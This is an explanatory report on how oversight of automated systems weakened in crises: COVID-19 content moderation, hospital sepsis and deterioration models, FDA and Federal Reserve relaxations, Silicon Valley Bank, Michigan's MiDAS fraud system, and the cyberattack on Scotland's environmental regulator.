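Platform use and the companies' rules also changed while the reviewers were away. People used the platforms more during lockdowns, and Michigan Public (2020) reported that messaging on Facebook's services rose by 50% in several of the worst-hit countries. More use means more posts and therefore more removals, which could explain part of YouTube's increase, but not why creators won twice as large a share of their appeals. The companies also introduced rules against false health claims in those weeks, which gave them new grounds for removing posts.

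New classifiers explain much of the rise in hate speech removals. Facebook had expanded its automated detection in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian and improved it in English and Burmese. The third-quarter figures support this explanation. A temporary shortage of reviewers should have a temporary effect, but hate speech removals stayed at about 22 million, while action against suicide posts on Instagram returned to its earlier level. That recovery can't be attributed entirely to returning reviewers, because Rosen reported in November that the pandemic was still disrupting the review workforce and gave better software some of the credit.

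By mid-May, most of Facebook's reviewers could do at least some work from home, so the second quarter includes some human review. The first quarter includes two weeks without the reviewers. The difference between the quarters therefore understates the full effect of losing them. But the counts could also swing widely for other reasons. The number of suicide and self-injury posts Facebook acted on had already dropped from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, and two weeks of disruption can hardly account for most of that drop.

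The three companies made the switch within days of each other, so none of them can serve as a control for the others. Some errors in those weeks were unrelated to the switch. When Facebook blocked links to *The Atlantic* and BuzzFeed as spam in March, users blamed the missing reviewers, but Zuckerberg attributed the error to a technical fault in a separate spam filter.

### The feedback that reviewers had provided

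Besides correcting individual decisions, reviewers produce a labelled example (a post together with a person's judgement of it) each time they confirm or reject a flag. Engineers can use some of these examples to train the next version of the classifier and others to measure how often the current one is wrong. YouTube described both uses. When software removes a video and nobody reviews it, the company gets no label. Using the software's decision as a training example would teach the classifier to repeat its own mistakes.

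This supply of labels shrank just as the companies needed new ones, because people were posting about a disease that was absent from the classifiers' training data. The need was greatest in languages other than English. Brookings' *COVID-19 is triggering a massive experiment in algorithmic content moderation* notes that classifiers already had less training data in less widely spoken languages, and that the companies prioritized some regions over others when assigning their remaining reviewers.

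Appeals also supply some labels, but only for posts that the company removed, not for harmful posts that it left up. Facebook estimates those by measuring prevalence, the percentage of all views that go to posts that break its rules. This requires people to check a sample, and in the second quarter Facebook could not calculate prevalence for violent and graphic content or for adult nudity. The number of violent posts it acted on on its main platform fell by 10 million that quarter, and without the prevalence figure nobody can tell whether users saw more violence or people posted less of it. Facebook first published a global prevalence figure for hate speech for the third quarter, 10 or 11 views in every 10,000, so there was no published pre-pandemic figure to compare it with.

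In April 2020, dozens of organisations and academics asked the companies to keep detailed records of what they removed automatically. Facebook later promised an independent audit of its enforcement figures, to start in 2021. Auditors can check whether a company counted its removals correctly, but if no reviewer assessed a post at the time, they would have to assess it themselves, if the company had kept it.

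### The reviewers' return

Facebook began planning for a small number of volunteers to return to its review offices in late April 2020. Manila Bulletin (2020) reported that most of Facebook's reviewers were still at home in November, and that the company did not ask them to look at the worst material there. About 200 contract moderators had just signed a petition for safer conditions as Facebook called people back to the office. YouTube was bringing more reviewers back by September, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020). YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, acknowledged that machines had been less precise than people.

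Software was still making some decisions without human review in October 2020, when a user in Brazil posted pictures on Instagram showing symptoms of breast cancer. Facebook's rules expressly allow nudity in such posts, but its classifier failed to recognise the Portuguese words for "breast cancer" on the image and removed the post. The user appealed without success. Facebook restored the post only in December, after the Oversight Board, which hears final appeals against its decisions, had taken up the case. The Board found that the removal showed a lack of proper human oversight. It recommended that Facebook tell users when software has moderated their posts and, in certain cases, let them appeal to a person.

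## Hospital prediction tools during COVID-19

Hospitals had to keep their nurses at work in spring 2020, unlike social media companies, which had sent their reviewers home. But COVID-19 changed the patients that hospital software was scoring and left staff little time to question the scores.

### Sepsis alerts and a new disease

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, sold by the health records company Epic Systems, estimates a patient's chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. It produces a score from 0 to 100. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 or higher triggered an alert.

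A sepsis prediction model learns which signs preceded sepsis in past patients. Fever is one of them, because a feverish hospital patient often has a bacterial infection. In April 2020, a feverish patient often had COVID-19 instead, so fever became weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis. This is an example of distribution shift, which medical researchers usually call dataset shift. Suppose 100 patients trigger alerts and 20 of them have bacterial sepsis. If COVID-19 brings in another 100 patients who trigger alerts without having bacterial sepsis, the share of correct alerts falls from 20% to 10%, even though the software has not changed.

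In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts that the model generated between November 2019 and April 2020. The hospitals belonged to four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri. The researchers lined up the records by the date of the first COVID-19 case, applied a threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The table gives daily figures for all 24 hospitals together.

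| Week starting | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first and fifth rows, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This explains some of the rise in alerts as a share of patients, but having fewer patients cannot increase the number of alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The rest of the rise, to 21%, must have come from patients who were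 sicker than usual or had COVID-19.

Wong and colleagues did not check whether the alerts were correct. Some may have been, since some COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill. But hospitals had designed their response to these alerts around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert could prompt the wrong steps. The model was probably weak to begin with. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) cites a test at a large academic hospital in which the model missed two thirds of patients with sepsis and had an AUC of 0.63. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient who develops the condition above a random one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

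### How Michigan switched the model off

The University of Michigan hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee, which governs its clinical AI, stopped the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported more alerts than they could handle. Karandeep Singh, who chaired the committee, co-wrote the 24-hospital study and, with Finlayson, Subbaswamy and others, a letter about the episode, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The letter attributes the "spurious alerting" to dataset shift, but the alert counts cannot establish that cause.

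Neither publication explains the committee's formal powers. But the hospital evidently had people in charge of its models, nurses could reach them, and it could disable the alerts without waiting for Epic or a regulator. A hospital without such a committee could not count on anyone outside to step in. In *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models*, the journalist Elise Reuter reported that the FDA did not regulate most clinical recommendation software as a medical device, so developers and hospitals had to vet it themselves.

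Switching off the model deprived patients with bacterial sepsis of a possible warning. The loss was probably small, because sepsis warning systems had not reliably improved patients' outcomes, as Wong and colleagues note. The committee would have faced a much harder choice if the tool had been proven to help patients.

*Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, a study of over 109,000 cases at a German university hospital, points out that nobody could foresee at the start of the pandemic how far the data would change. Developers could therefore retrain or otherwise adjust a model only in retrospect.

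Michigan's method also depended on complaints from some of its busiest staff. Finlayson and colleagues recommend making it easy for clinicians to report problems, telling them what happened to their reports, and having the committee monitor the model's performance as well. Monitoring matters because people notice when a model gives too many alerts. If COVID-19 had instead made the model miss more cases of sepsis, the nurses would have had fewer alerts and less reason to complain.

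### A deterioration score that hospitals adopted first and tested later

In March 2020, Michigan's hospital expected at least three times as many patients as its 1,000 beds could hold. It planned a field hospital in an indoor running track and needed a way to choose patients stable enough to go there. According to Reuter, two weeks before the planned opening, it decided to use another Epic product, the Deterioration Index. Every 15 minutes, the model combines a patient's age, vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments into a score from 0 to 100. A high score means the patient may soon need intensive care or die.

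Epic built its Deterioration Index on data from 2012 to 2016. Singh, Valley and colleagues (2021) noted in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* that no peer-reviewed study had tested the index on any group of patients, and that hospitals were using it in conflicting ways, with very different thresholds. In May 2020, Epic announced that 21 organisations were using it for more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients (Epic, 2020). Hospitals would normally have tested such a tool on hundreds of patients first, according to a STAT article summarised in KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'*.

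Michigan could test the index quickly because it had been calculating scores for all its inpatients since late 2018 without showing them to clinicians. Singh and colleagues examined 392 COVID-19 hospitalisations from March to May 2020, of which 103 ended in intensive care, mechanical ventilation or death. The index had an AUC of 0.79 and, at the threshold they chose for high risk, flagged about 54 hospitalisations. Roughly 40 of these patients deteriorated, typically a day after the first flag, but the index missed about 63 others, so a lower score offered little reassurance. Epic reported in its own announcement that the index had shown a high risk more than three hours ahead in over 40% of cases in which a patient needed a ventilator, which means it gave no such warning in up to 60%.

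Low scores mattered more for the field hospital. Of the patients who stayed below a second threshold for their first 48 hours, 90% did not deteriorate later. Singh told Reuter that the team did not think this was enough to base a decision on. The expected surge of patients never came, so the hospital did not have to decide. Its rapid response teams used the score only as a prompt to check on patients.

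Later studies found similar accuracy in other patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled seven studies of the index, with 542,983 hospital encounters, and also found an AUC of 0.79. The index seems to have ranked COVID-19 patients about as well as others, perhaps because low oxygen and a fast pulse are dangerous whatever the cause. Its alert thresholds transferred less well between the two groups. In *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, 20.6% of COVID-19 patients deteriorated, compared with 4.2% of other patients, so an alert at the same score can be right far more often for COVID-19 patients than for others.

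The Michigan study found no difference in scores by race or sex, but it included only 42 hospitalisations of patients with a recorded race other than Black or white, and only four of those had a bad outcome. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) covered 13,737 patients and found that the index performed worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

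Some hospitals considered these tools too risky to use. Reuters asked 80 hospitals in early 2021 about their pandemic tools, and 12 of the 26 that replied had used machine learning or automated decision systems. Duke Health, UC San Francisco Health and Dignity Health had chosen not to. Erich Huang, who oversaw data quality at Duke, doubted that a model suited to last month's conditions would suit next month's. Stanford tested its own model on 159 past patients and checked it with a hospital group in Utah, which took several months. By the time Stanford was ready to introduce the model, cases were falling, and it shelved the plan.

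The hospitals that adopted the index early were fortunate. In March 2020 they had no published evidence that it would perform better on COVID-19 patients than the sepsis model, which came from the same company and was also widely used.

### Hundreds of new models

Researchers also built prediction models specifically for COVID-19, faster than anyone could check them. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020), a repeatedly updated review in the BMJ, found that there were already 66 by 7 April 2020. It rated every one at high or unclear risk of bias and advised against using any of them. "Bias" here means study flaws that are likely to make a model look more accurate than it is, rather than unfairness to a group of patients.

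The final version of the review by Wynants and colleagues covers 731 models or tests of models. They assessed the 606 that predicted who would catch COVID-19 or how ill patients would become, and rated 545 (90%) at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 (5%) at low risk. Two thirds of the 606 had too few patients, and more than half were inadequately evaluated. A high risk of bias does not prove that a model is inaccurate, but even in the sound studies, accuracy can fall considerably in new patients. On a scale equivalent to AUC, scores in these studies ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 when researchers tested a model during its development and from 0.56 to 0.78 when they tested one on outside data.

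Developers had released about four in ten of the new models in a form clinicians could use, such as a web calculator. The review does not report how many clinicians used them. It names five models that performed adequately in studies at low risk of bias. Another review, *A Systematic Review of Predictor Composition, Outcomes, Risk of Bias, and Validation*, recommends only the 4C Mortality Score for clinical use.

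The reviewers also struggled to keep up with the volume of papers. They had screened 4,909 titles by the first update and 126,978 by the last. From July 2020 they stopped adding papers that had not passed peer review, and they later dropped models for diagnosis because tests had become widely available. Their last search was in February 2021, but the journal did not accept the final version until July 2022. A hospital choosing a model in the winter of 2021–22 therefore had no up-to-date assessment from them.

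### What the FDA relaxed, and for how long

The FDA, which had stopped most of its factory inspections, relaxed its requirements for new medical devices, including software. It issued emergency use authorisations, which allow a specific product to be used without normal approval after the health secretary declares that an emergency justifies this. It also exercised enforcement discretion, announcing that it would not enforce certain requirements for whole categories of devices.

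FDA's *Other Medical Device EUAs* lists emergency authorisations for two predictive screening tools, one from CLEW Medical in May 2020 and COViage in September. COViage came from Dascena, which builds diagnostic tools with machine learning, according to NS Medical Devices. The list also includes ELEFT, which screens electrocardiograms for signs of a weakly pumping heart.

The FDA used enforcement discretion for imaging systems, digital pathology and digital treatments for psychiatric disorders, all of which can contain AI. Its policy on remote patient monitoring devices included a section on clinical decision support software for COVID-19. These relaxations probably made little difference to the most common hospital models. In Reuter's survey, none of the models that hospitals had developed themselves had FDA clearance, and most of the tools they had bought had not been through any regulatory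 review.

The US public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023, and most of the enforcement policies lapsed 180 days later, after 7 November. The FDA's *Transition Plan for Medical Devices That Fall Within Enforcement Policies* (2023) set out three phases, in the first of which manufacturers were to start following the rules on reporting injuries and malfunctions "if not already doing so". The FDA evidently thought that some manufacturers were not following these rules. If so, it had been receiving fewer reports of harm from devices that it had also checked less before they reached patients.

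The FDA initially limited its relaxed policy on remote monitoring devices to the duration of the emergency, as Respiratory Therapy reported in 2020. In October 2023, it issued a lasting version that still allows most such devices in patients' homes and some software changes under enforcement discretion, according to C&M Health Law's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Enforcement Policy for Non-Invasive Remote Monitoring Devices* (2023).

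Emergency authorisations have lasted longer still, because they rest on a legal declaration separate from the public health emergency. In August 2026 the FDA confirmed that existing authorisations for COVID-19 devices remained in effect. The health department has decided to end the declarations for devices on 26 December 2026, more than three and a half years after the public health emergency ended. To keep selling these products, manufacturers will then need approval through the FDA's normal routes, according to Goodwin's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026).

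### Checking hospital models in 2025 and 2026

Recent evaluations show how some hospitals check a model in use, but not how many do so routinely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) compared a sepsis model's scores with outcomes in 31,951 hospitalisations, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the model caught 62% of cases and raised six false alerts for every true one. Its AUC was 0.86, so a model with a respectable AUC can still raise many false alerts when the condition is rare.

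The result of such a check depends on what the evaluators count. The Deterioration Index produces 480 scores for a patient who stays five days, so counting each score separately gives that patient far more weight than someone who stays for one day. A nurse, however, wants to know whether the model gave a useful warning about the patient at all. Byrd and colleagues found that the index performed acceptably when they counted scores and poorly when they counted hospital stays.

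Both methods require someone to establish afterwards which patients really had sepsis or deteriorated. Rao and colleagues reported that this information is often missing even in ordinary conditions, and it is harder to obtain when the wards are full. Alerts are much easier to count. Singh, speaking about the 24-hospital study, recommended watching for sudden jumps in their number, but the number can be slow to rise. In the second week after the first COVID-19 case, the 24 hospitals had slightly fewer alerts than usual, and in the third week they had only 9% more than before the pandemic. By then the share of patients with an alert had risen from 9% to 15%. A committee watching the share would have had an earlier warning, but it would still have needed someone to look into the cause, because part of the rise came from the cancelled operations.

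## Financial crises: paused bank examinations and Michigan's automated fraud findings

Bank supervisors relaxed their oversight in the same month as the FDA did. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, stopped most of its regular bank examinations eleven days after the president declared an emergency. By then the pandemic had also set off a panic in the financial markets. A financial crisis can also weaken oversight more slowly, through the debts and budget cuts it causes. Michigan's unemployment agency was deep in debt after the 2008 recession, and in 2013 it began using software to issue fraud accusations automatically.

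### Twelve weeks without regular examinations

When Federal Reserve staff examine a bank, they look at it closely, rate it and list the problems it has to fix. Between examinations, they monitor the bank by meeting its managers and reading its internal reports. On 24 March 2020 the Federal Reserve (2020) announced that it would stop regular examinations of banks with less than $100 billion in assets, except in critical or urgent cases, such as banks it already rated less than satisfactory. For larger banks, it postponed a significant part of that spring's examinations. It also gave banks 90 more days to fix most of the problems examiners had already found.

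Unlike the FDA, the Fed mainly wanted to ease the burden on the banks it oversaw, which were adapting their operations and dealing with customers in difficulty. Its examiners had to work remotely, but that alone did not prevent examinations, which were still remote when the Federal Reserve (2020) resumed them for all banks on 15 June, after twelve weeks.

In the meantime the Fed relied on monitoring, according to its *Supervisory Developments*. The largest banks sent in daily figures on their liquidity (the cash they could raise at short notice). Examiners spoke to some large banks every day, and contacted banks with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets weekly and smaller ones from time to time. Monitoring was probably better than an examination for noticing that a bank was about to run out of cash, but it was worse for finding anything the bank had misunderstood, because the figures and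 the explanations both came from the bank.

Emergency relief for borrowers also affected the data banks could use to check their credit models. Supervisors encouraged banks to give struggling customers more time to pay, and banks generally did not have to classify the changed loans as troubled. This may well have prevented needless defaults. But if a model had correctly predicted that a borrower would get into difficulty, the bank's records could still list that borrower as an ordinary customer, and a bank that later checked the model against those records could count the prediction as a mistake.

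As examinations resumed, the Fed focused first on higher-risk banks, according to regreport.info's *Bowman says as exams resume, Fed's initial focus is on higher-risk banks* (2020). The FDA had made a similar choice when it could visit only a few factories.

### A trading record that started nine weeks late

In the same weeks, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, delayed the Consolidated Audit Trail, a new single record of orders and trades across those markets. The SEC had ordered it after the flash crash of 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes and regulators needed months to reconstruct what automated trading had done.

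Large brokers, and smaller ones that already reported to an older audit trail, were due to start reporting their orders to the new Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) in April 2020. In March, SEC staff in effect suspended the deadline until 20 May by issuing a letter saying they would not recommend action against the self-regulatory bodies responsible for enforcing it, as Debevoise's *SEC Issues Relief from CAT Reporting Requirements* (2020) explains. The SEC then issued a formal order on 20 April allowing a later start in stages. A-Team Insight's *SEC Delays CAT Reporting Due to COVID-19 Concerns* gives the new date as 22 June, nine weeks after the original one, and adds that firms still had to meet interim testing deadlines.

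Perkins Coie's *The SEC Stays Busy* (2020) reports that the SEC's staff wanted brokers' employees working on the audit trail to be free for critical operations. A firm may depend on the same engineers to keep its systems running and to build the records that regulators will use to check them, and in an emergency the records are easier to postpone.

The nine-week delay was short for a project that had already taken most of a decade, and even the original date would have been too late to capture the turmoil of March. But if a second flash crash had happened in May 2020, regulators would again have had to reconstruct the brokers' part of it from older records.

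### Whether the pause contributed to Silicon Valley Bank's collapse

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which mostly served technology and life sciences companies, was still below the $100 billion asset threshold when the Fed stopped regular examinations. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Much of its money came from large, uninsured deposits, and the bank had invested them in long-term securities that lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and California's bank regulator closed SVB the next day.

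The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision seven weeks later. The review blamed the bank's managers and board, supervisors who underestimated the danger and were slow to make the bank fix known problems, and looser rules and less assertive supervision since 2018. It listed the pandemic last, as "a final factor".

The pause did have some effect, as the Fed cancelled examinations of SVB while the bank was growing quickly. In 2021 SVB's assets passed $100 billion and a new, larger team took over its supervision. The team started from an assessment issued that May, which relied on work from the previous autumn and rated the bank satisfactory. In November 2021 the team found six serious weaknesses in how SVB managed its liquidity, but questioned whether they could reasonably lower a rating that their colleagues had confirmed in July. The first downgrade came only in August 2022.

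Staffing had been a problem for longer. According to the Federal Reserve, the number of people in bank supervision fell by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%. Each supervisor therefore had about 41% more assets to oversee, before adjusting for inflation. Scheduled hours for supervising SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020. The pandemic accounts for part of the 2020 drop, but hours were already falling. About eight people supervised SVB until 2021, when the Fed approved a team of 20. At the end of 2022, that team had 15 full-time members.

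Even so, a shortage of examinations cannot explain most of what went wrong. The pause ended 33 months before SVB failed, and by then supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against the bank, about three times as many as at similar banks. They spent more than seven months drafting an agreement committing SVB to fix its main weaknesses, but the bank collapsed before they delivered it. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, remediation was the weakest part of the supervision. Staff told reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

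SVB's models made the danger harder to see. In April 2022 the bank was over its own limit for interest-rate risk. Its managers changed the model's assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits there, which fixed the reported breach without reducing the risk. Supervisors had noticed weaknesses in this area in 2020 and 2021 but only gave advice, and they did not issue a formal finding that SVB's simulations were unreliable until November 2022.

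The Fed was judging its own work, and it acknowledged that the causes of a single failure are hard to separate. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, similarly found that it had too few staff to supervise Signature Bank, which failed two days after SVB (Fortune, 2023).

### How Michigan automated its fraud findings

Unemployment in Michigan peaked at 15.3% in the recession that followed the 2008 crisis. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the state cut $3 billion from its spending between 2009 and 2011, and that its Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. Around the same time, the state's auditor found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three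 years. The agency hired contractors to build the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which would check whether people were eligible for benefits and look for fraud.

Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* reconstructs how MiDAS worked from court documents and interviews with lawyers. The system searched the records of employers and claimants for signs of fraud. It then sent a questionnaire to the flagged person's mailbox on the benefits website, which someone who no longer claimed benefits had little reason to open. Anyone who did not reply within ten days could receive a letter with a finding of fraud. They then had 30 days to appeal before the system began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. The agency later admitted that most cases had gone through all these steps without human review.

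One cause of false findings was the way the agency averaged wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and truthfully claims benefits for the other eight weeks. Averaging gives $500 for every week, so the worker seems to have hidden $500 in each week on benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this method. The records that the Detroit Free Press obtained point to a separate fault in importing data, which meant that MiDAS often generated accusations from incomplete information, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

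Carr reports that people lost homes and cars and went bankrupt because of the fraud findings, and that some were still failing credit checks years later. When they challenged the findings, their lawyers discovered that the state could produce no evidence to support the findings.

### What the re-examination found

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency's first re-examination found that 93% of the findings it checked were wrong. This figure, the best known about MiDAS, covers 22,427 cases that the computer decided alone, according to the Associated Press (2017).

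The final count is larger, and the error rate is lower. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives results for every fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed. The last column is calculated from its percentages.

| Who made the finding | Cases | Share reversed | Reversed, approximately |
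|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Findings that an investigator had handled were reversed about half as often, which suggests that human review helped, although the system may have passed investigators a different kind of case. Even so, 44% of the findings they handled were reversed, which is a very high error rate. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in this group, and 72% of them came from averaged wages. An investigator who accepts the computer's faulty calculation will reach the same wrong answer.

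According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. Intent mattered because a finding of fraud brought a penalty of four times the overpayment, on top of repayment. The agency was again assessing its own decisions, but it had little reason to exaggerate its mistakes.

Appeals could have revealed the problem earlier. The state auditor reported in February 2016 that only 8% of appeals had upheld the finding of fraud, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But appeals settled only about 7% of all the cases from this period, and as on Instagram in 2020, the low number of appeals did not mean that mistakes were rare. In April 2016 the auditor found that one reason for the low number was that the agency had not notified people properly in 2014, so they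 could not appeal in time.

### How long the correction took

The agency stopped automatic findings in August 2015, after 22 months, and after that only trained staff could decide that someone had committed fraud. Re-examining the old cases took another 24 months, so someone accused through MiDAS in October 2013 could have waited almost four years for a person to check the finding. The state replaced the agency's head in January 2017 and began refunding $20.8 million.

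Claimants filed a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, in 2015, and Michigan's Court of Claims approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024. The settlement compensated about 3,000 people for the wider damage, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. They made up about 6% of the 49,910 people in the agency's review. According to the AI Incident Database, only people who had wages or other assets seized on or after 9 March 2015 could qualify.

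### How far the recession explains MiDAS

The recession gave Michigan reasons to automate. The agency was in debt, the state was cutting its budget, and an auditor had just criticised it for failing to collect money. But MiDAS started more than four years after the recession officially ended, and the state had time to test it and plan for reviewers. An agency under the same pressure could have bought the same software and had employees confirm each finding.

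Some people blame policy instead. According to Bridge Michigan, Governor Rick Snyder had signed laws restricting benefit eligibility two years before MiDAS began, and the share of jobless residents who qualified fell from 40% to 27% by 2019. Steve Gray, who ran the agency from 2019, argued that the low rate was deliberately built into the system. Gray was not a neutral source, since he had exposed the false findings as an advocate for claimants and worked for the next governor. The eligibility laws could also have lowered the rate without MiDAS.

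The false findings would also have done little to reduce the agency's debt, since the $20.8 million in refunds equals about 0.5% of the $3.8 billion it owed in 2010. The recession probably explains why Michigan wanted a system that would find fraud cheaply, but it does not explain the averaging of wages, the missing data or the decision to leave out human review. Public criticism, more than any economic recovery, led the agency to bring reviewers back. Carr notes that Rhode Island, Arkansas and Idaho had similar trouble with systems meant to save money and time.

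### How supervisors oversee banks' models in 2026

US banks follow different rules from state agencies. From 2011, regulators issued guidance on how banks should manage the risk that a model is wrong or misused. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced that guidance. The Fed's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes good practice as validating a model, which means testing whether it performs as expected and where its limits lie, and then comparing its outputs with actual outcomes once it is in use. If the two diverge, the bank adjusts or rebuilds the model.

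The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It covers traditional statistical models and older kinds of AI but leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. It also leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, so a bank calculation that averaged wages as Michigan did would probably not count as a model.

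The OCC filled part of this gap in November with a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order, and tells examiners to consider the consequences of a failure before the sophistication of the technology. For example, it says a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework covers human oversight, testing, record-keeping and how a bank would keep critical services going if an AI system failed. It gives examiners questions to ask but sets no new requirements for banks.

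Examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, received their own guide in September, with suggested questions, documents and risk levels. Much of a bank's AI comes from outside suppliers, which may not share their code or data. Regulators have proposed new guidance on suppliers, which is also non-binding, and are taking comments until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

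Officials disagree about how hard examiners should press banks. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a rule that requires examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation (OCC, 2026). SVB's case partly supports this, since only seven of its 31 unresolved findings directly concerned liquidity or interest rates, the risks that brought it down. But three others, from May 2022, concerned its board, risk management and internal audit, and a bank with a better board might have dealt with the seven. The rule could matter more for AI, because poor testing or missing logs are process problems until the system causes a loss. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop such limits on examiners because of the risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.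 The Fed's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, favours lighter supervision of low-risk uses, according to *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026).

Banks normally validate a model before they first use it, but under the April guidance an "urgent business need" can justify using it sooner. The bank should then explain the model's limits to the people concerned and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. In a crisis like that of March 2020, a bank could start using an unvalidated credit model in the same week that its supervisor postponed its next examination. The guidance sets no deadline for completing the validation.

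## Cyberattacks on regulators

A cyberattack can disable a regulator while the factories or banks it oversees carry on as usual, whereas the pandemic disrupted both at the same time. In December 2020, criminals cut Scotland's environmental regulator off from most of its data. Hackers also read emails at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, until February 2025. They did less visible damage, but some of the largest banks stopped sending the OCC information electronically after learning how much the hackers had seen.

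### How Scotland's environmental regulator lost its systems

The Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA) has about 1,300 staff, who issue Scotland's flood warnings, give businesses environmental permits and check that they obey the law. Ransomware began running on its network just after midnight on Christmas Eve 2020. On-call staff reacted at once, but it was morning before they could reach the managers they were supposed to alert, according to a review SEPA (2021) published ten months later. The attackers encrypted, stole or deleted most of the agency's data overnight, according to Audit Scotland's *SEPA continues to count cost of cyber-attack*.

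Before the attack, SEPA had tested its emergency response regularly and run a trial cyber exercise. It kept three copies of its data at two sites, with one copy offline, but the attack affected both sites because of how the network was designed. SEPA had also stored its emergency plans and contact lists on the network, so staff had to work from memory and ring people they happened to know at the police and other organisations.

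SEPA's defences do not seem to have been unusually weak before the attack. Police Scotland concluded that SEPA was not poorly protected, and the Scottish Business Resilience Centre rated its cyber security as mature, though the centre and the accountancy firm Azets both recommended looking into round-the-clock security monitoring. SEPA had commissioned these reviews, but Scotland's Auditor General, whom it had not commissioned, also called its defences good, according to BBC News' *Full cost of 2020 cyber attack on Sepa still not known*.

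### What SEPA kept going first

SEPA prioritised flood forecasting, flood warnings and its pollution hotline, which staff could run without the main network because of earlier planning. Audit Scotland confirms that key services such as flood warnings were running within 24 hours. In the first ten months, SEPA responded to every environmental incident in the two most serious categories, cleared its backlog of planning cases and processed applications for permits and licences.

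That order is easy to defend, since people can die if a flood warning comes late. But somebody would notice if any of these services stopped. Residents complain about a missing flood warning and businesses about a late permit, whereas a company exceeding its pollution limit has no reason to complain that nobody has checked. SEPA's list of completed work is therefore little help in estimating how many routine checks it missed.

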